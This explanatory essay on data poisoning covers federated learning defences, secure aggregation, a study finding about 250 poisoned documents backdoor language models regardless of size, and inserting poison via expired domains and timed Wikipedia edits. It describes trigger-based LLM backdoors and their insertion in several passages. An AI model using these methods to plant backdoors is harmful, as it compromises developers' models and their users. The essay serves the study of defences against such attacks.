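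The study's measure of damage also makes plain averaging look more robust than it is. Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Their attack on plain averaging enlarges the malicious update enormously, and they note that one such update ruins the model. Over 500 rounds with 50 clients each, the chance that the server picks at least one attacker is about 92%. Most of those runs therefore probably ended with a useless model, and the table shows its accuracy before that happened. An operator could recover that accuracy by restoring a saved copy, but the measure misses a late collapse, which accumulative poisoning is designed to cause.

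The results for robust rules are more convincing. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the best accuracy fell by no more than about one point at the estimated shares of malicious clients. A separate test ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates, ten times the estimated limit. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean fully resisted the attack, and clipping lost less than 5 points of accuracy. Clipping takes the server about as much computation as plain averaging, whereas Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates, which is about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 clients.

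Capping the amount of data per client also helped. In the table, each malicious client held 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples, while an honest client held about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. When the cap was 100 times the honest average and the server used a robust rule, data poisoning had a negligible effect.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated poisoned data from customers in consortia of banks or hospitals and found no effect, even under plain averaging. They did not test malicious updates in this setting, arguing that an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally run computer system for a long time, or a member would have to break its contract. That is a judgement about motives and security, and a single dishonest member would make it wrong.

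All these tests used untargeted attacks. The paper points out that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a system with advanced defences, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't extend to backdoors. In the shorter Neurotoxin attack, one malicious device supplied about 0.2% of all updates, which is well below the shares in most experiments but still 20 times the estimate for production.

A small loss of accuracy can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that 85% was possible, because no reliable benchmark exists for the task. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues instead that a server can easily detect and correct an attack on accuracy. That is plausible for a sudden collapse, but much less so for a loss of a few points present from the start.

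### When the server can't see single updates

Secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server, makes most defences in this field unusable. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server sums the updates.

Suppose three clients, A, B and C, send one value each, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. A and B share the number 62, A and C share 17, and B and C share 88.

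| Client | True value | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 62 + 17 | 83 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 62 + 88 | 31 |
| C | 30 | 30 − 17 − 88 | 25 |
| Sum | 39 | | 139, which wraps to 39 |

C's value is far larger than the others, but it reaches the server as the smallest number. A real protocol does this for every coordinate. It also needs a way to remove the leftover random numbers when a phone disconnects halfway through.

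Client software can still cap the amount of data and clip updates before hiding them. This works against data poisoning, where the attacker has not altered the software, but an attacker who controls the device can skip both steps unless clients must prove they kept to the limits. Without such proofs, norm clipping, which needs little computation and performed well in the production simulations, conflicts with the privacy protection that a phone-based service may want.

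A server could also sum clients' values in small groups and compare the sums, but this makes a malicious value much harder to detect. If honest values have a standard deviation of 1, a malicious value 5 standard deviations from the mean is obvious on its own. The sum of 25 honest values has a standard deviation of 5, so the same shift moves a group's sum by only one standard deviation.

### Language models and 250 documents

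Large language models learn to predict text from huge collections of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

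They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

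The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which shows how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means each token was as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than the percentage.

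Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made it answer in German. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The poisoned models learned to produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the work that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

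### Where in training the poison appeared

Further experiments used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers took copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training batches and trained each on fully poisoned batches. When they held the learning rate constant, all three copies learned the backdoor within about four batches. The amount of earlier training on clean text made no clear difference.

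In tests where poison made up between 10% and 50% of a 1,024-sample batch, attacks that used denser batches needed more poisoned samples to achieve the same effect. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, scattering poison thinly through a large dataset requires fewer poisoned samples and makes the poison less conspicuous in any one batch.

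Later clean training slowly weakened the backdoor and made it harder to find. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language on phrases that only resembled the trigger, and a tester might have found one of these phrases by chance. Clean training soon removed most of these mistakes, while the backdoor still partly worked. Poisoning early therefore gives an attacker a weaker but more precise backdoor.

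The position of the poisoned examples mattered more in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Poison spread evenly through the data worked best. Poison at the beginning mostly lost its effect, with success falling to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more examples at a constant learning rate, but was ineffective when the learning rate fell steadily to a low value. This matches the earlier calculation that an attacker who relies on data can start too late.

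Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked faster. For the German backdoor, the researchers trained the models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples were enough to substantially reduce the attack's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same approach reduced it to almost zero in Pythia. But the researchers already knew which behaviour to train against, unlike a developer facing an unknown backdoor.

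### Would a filter have caught the documents?

The study measured whether the attack worked and whether the model behaved normally without the trigger. It ran no detector on the poisoned documents, so it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

A filter that scores each document for unpredictable text could probably catch the gibberish documents, but it would also flag many clean ones. Suppose the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 260 million documents. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 260,000 clean documents, so even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. That is too many to review by hand to identify an attack, but a developer could delete every flagged document and lose only 0.1% of the data.

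The filter wouldn't have to be perfect either. Removing 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, which failed at every model size. The attacker could respond by planting more, but would need 2,500 to get 250 past a filter that removes 90%. The number an attacker must plant therefore depends heavily on the filter, though hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

Less conspicuous poison would be a harder test for a filter. The Pythia poison, for example, was ordinary text with a three-word trigger and a passage in German, a language common on the web. A filter that drops examples with isolated gradients, as EPIC does for images, might also miss documents that share a trigger, because their gradients could be similar.

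Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. This order helps a developer who keeps the data and inspects it again later. However, the attacker can test the poison against published filters beforehand, and the defender doesn't know which trigger to look for.

### Getting poison into public datasets

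An attacker also has to get the poison into the data a developer will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do this without access to the developer's systems.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. In 2022, researchers checked ten datasets for expired domains that were for sale. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, and that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset. The attacker can't change the captions, which rules out some attacks.

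The second method exploits datasets built from periodic copies of a site such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's copying process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate to the minute when it will reach a given article and edit the page just before. Moderators usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps the attacker's text.

Both methods show why checking the source of data can work better than checking its content. Against the first, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, for every image. This detects any replaced image, however ordinary it looks and whatever its gradient. It also rejects images that a website has merely resized or recompressed, and it can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainers first saw it. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks.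 For Wikipedia, they suggest copying articles in a random order, or waiting for moderators before accepting an edit.

This work proves that an attacker could insert the data, but it does not prove that a model trained on it would fail. Similarly, the language-model study states that it did not demonstrate a complete attack, because it did not show a backdoor surviving realistic later training.

### Spam filters

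Spam filters have faced poisoning attempts for much longer. A Bayesian filter learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and many such filters keep learning from messages that users mark. Spammers add words typical of legitimate mail to their messages, partly to get the messages delivered and partly to corrupt what the filter learns.

In 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming tried adding random words to spam to get it past a filter called POPFile, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He found words that worked by sending 10,000 messages to one user, each with a hidden remote image that signalled when the user opened the message. But few spammers could justify that effort for a single recipient, and a mail program that blocks remote images prevents this feedback.

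Corrupting the filter's training worked better in the laboratory. Stern, Mason and Shepherd, also in 2004, added common English words to the spam from which a filter learned. In one test, the share of flagged messages that were legitimate rose from 6% to 16%. Users soon notice when they lose real mail, so this kind of poisoning is hard to hide. In 2005, Lowd and Meek found that retraining the filter stopped the attacks they tried, even when the new training data included poisoned messages.

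### What a short list of incidents can mean

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. This may be because few people try. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone who controls thousands of phones could make money sooner by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. A poisoner has to wait for training to finish and hope that the backdoor survives.

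Operators may also fail to detect attacks, especially if secure aggregation leaves no individual updates to examine afterwards. Even a clear anomaly may not be an attack. People already buy expired domains to show advertisements or spread malware, so a replaced image doesn't prove that anyone meant to poison a model.

Companies may also find poisoned data and not disclose it, since an announcement could embarrass them or help the next attacker. Anthropic's summary calls for better defences but doesn't describe how the company screens its own training data, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the company's filters have ever caught any poison.

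Separating these explanations would require knowing what share of attacks the checks detect. A developer could estimate this by planting harmless poison in its own data, without telling the team that runs the filters, and counting how much the team catches. Suppose auditors then examine 50 independent training runs and find no real attack. At 95% confidence, the true share of poisoned runs could be as high as about 6.5% if their checks detect 90% of attacks, or about 58% if they detect only 10%.

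Developers would also need to keep copies of their data, with the source and date of each document, so they could search it again with better detectors. An outside body would need confidential access to the flags that companies investigated, and to their conclusions, to find cases that companies had not disclosed. It could then publish the number of confirmed cases without naming the companies, along with the number of runs checked and the detection rate on poison planted as a test.
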